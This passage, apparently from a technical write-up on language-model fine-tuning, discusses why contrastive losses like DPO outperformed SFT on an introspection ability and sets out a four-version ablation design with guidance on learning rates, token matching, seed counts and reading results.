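Every standard contrastive loss produced the ability, and none of the SFT runs did. Adding a KL penalty to SFT did not help, so staying close to the reference model does not explain the difference. SFT gave similar results on the chosen and the rejected responses, but swapping the preferred response in DPO reversed the result. The useful information was therefore in the difference between the two responses.

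The shuffled run needs more cautious interpretation. Shuffling presumably assigned the labels at random, which should remove any consistent preference, yet the score rose by 12 points, almost half the rise under standard DPO. Part of the reason may be that a model can score zero without any skill, by always denying that it detects anything. That is still higher than the score of the SFT model, which gives many false positives.

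The SFT results are also indistinguishable from the starting model's, given their uncertainty. SFT may teach the wrong thing, or the model may have learned little at all from 5,000 examples at the chosen learning rate. A sweep over learning rates would help determine which explanation is right.

The preference pairs appear to have been a stored set, so the experiment does not test whether fresh samples from the policy would have had the same effect. The theorem suggests they might not, because in the linear regime, online DPO with fixed chosen responses should resemble SFT with a KL penalty, which failed here. Running that online version would test the theorem more sharply than another comparison of benchmark averages, because the two possible outcomes are almost 30 points apart.

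### Four versions of the run

Anyone testing their own run needs to compare more than SFT and online DPO, because the two differ in several ways at once. Online DPO weights each chosen response separately, pulls the policy towards the reference model, and adds noise. Comparing four versions can separate these effects.

| Version | Separate weights for chosen responses? | Pull towards the reference? | Noise from rejected scores? |
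|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | no | no | no |
| SFT with a KL penalty of strength β/2 | no | yes | some |
| DPO with uninformative rejected responses | yes | no | yes |
| Fixed-chosen online DPO | yes | yes | yes |

The third version requires some care. Gibberish, which Cai and colleagues used as a control for stored pairs, is not neutral, because its mean score is not zero and lowering its probability can move other responses too. A cleaner control draws two independent responses, y and y′, from the current policy for each prompt. It uses y′ only to calculate the pair weight, and y only for the rejected score. A training step then follows

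β · w(y_w, y′) · ( s(y_w) − s(y) )

Since the weight no longer depends on y, the rejected half averages to zero at every step. The chosen half is the same on average as in online DPO when both start from the same policy. The code has to treat the weight as a constant so that no gradient flows through it.

The KL penalty also needs fresh samples, so this version saves no generation compared with online DPO. The code for the penalty has to avoid the gradient error that Tang and Munos found. The reason to run this version is to see whether the penalty explains the result.

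If a judge picks the chosen and rejected responses from the policy's own samples, the SFT version should train on fresh winners from its own policy. Winners collected during the DPO run would come from another model, which DPO had already improved.

### Matching the runs

With SGD, the SFT learning rate should be β/2 times the rate for fixed-chosen online DPO, as in the earlier sweep. This conversion holds if both losses sum the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. DPO sums them, but SFT code usually averages them. With averaging, the SFT rate has to be 300 times higher if the responses have 300 tokens on average.

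With AdamW, equal learning rates are only a starting point, and each version again needs to be run at three rates, a factor of three apart. Pan and colleagues tested only one rate per method, so the better method in their experiment may simply have had the better rate.

The versions should also train on the same number of chosen tokens, from the same prompts in the same order. Matching the number of steps or examples is not enough if one pipeline truncates long responses or packs several examples together. The rejected responses are extra text by design, so the compute used on them should be reported separately.

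A check before training can catch mistakes in the code. At the starting policy, the gradient from the chosen responses should be exactly β/2 times the SFT gradient. The average gradient from the rejected responses should shrink to about a tenth of its size when there are a hundred times as many of them. If this average levels off as more are added, the samples do not come from the exact policy that the loss is training. Common causes are a sampling temperature below 1, filtering, and a prompt template that differs between generation and training.

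### How many seeds

The number of seeds needed depends on the smallest difference that would justify generating rejected responses. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point on the main benchmark. The 95 per cent interval around a difference is then about 2.3 points either way with three seeds per version, 1.5 with five, and 0.9 with ten. If three seeds show no difference, there could still be a true advantage of about 2 points, which many teams would want.

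Using the same seeds for all versions can narrow the interval, because runs with the same seed then see the data in the same order. The seed apparently did not change that order in some of Li's runs, so whether it does is worth checking.

Such a test takes substantial compute. Pan and colleagues report about 10 seconds per training step on a server with eight H20 GPUs. At that speed, one of their UltraFeedback runs takes about seven hours, and four versions with five seeds each take six days. The same 20 runs on Open Assistant 2 take 16 hours, but each has only about 290 steps. Online DPO starts out as SFT, so the two will look alike in a run that is too short, even if they would differ later.

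### Reading the results

The final scores mean little without a measure of how far each policy has moved, so every version needs the same monitoring as an ordinary run. If online DPO scores higher than SFT at the end but the two score the same at equal divergence, SFT has probably just trained for too long.

| Result | Probable meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All four match, and all have moved clearly | The rejected samples add nothing measurable | Use SFT |
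| All four match, but stay near the start | The test has not begun to separate them | Train longer or raise the learning rate |
| Online DPO and SFT with KL match, and beat the other two | The pull towards the reference helps | Try a lower SFT rate or earlier stopping, which need no samples |
| Online DPO and the uninformative control match, and beat the other two | The weights on the chosen responses help | Weight the SFT examples by how much the model has already learned |
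| Online DPO beats all three | The effects work together, or the run is outside the linear regime | Check the spread of βΔ and the age of the samples |
| Online DPO and the control both trail SFT | Noise is slowing training | Use several rejected samples per prompt, or a higher rate |
| Online DPO trails the control | The rejected samples may include good answers | Have a judge compare them with the chosen responses |

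If online DPO has the higher average score, it is worth checking the individual tasks before adopting it. SPIN gained most of its advantage on two of six benchmarks and slightly lowered the score on MMLU. Methods that tie on the average can also differ in a behaviour that the benchmarks leave out, as the introspection experiment shows. If the run targets such a behaviour, that behaviour needs its own test, with the same four versions and seeds.
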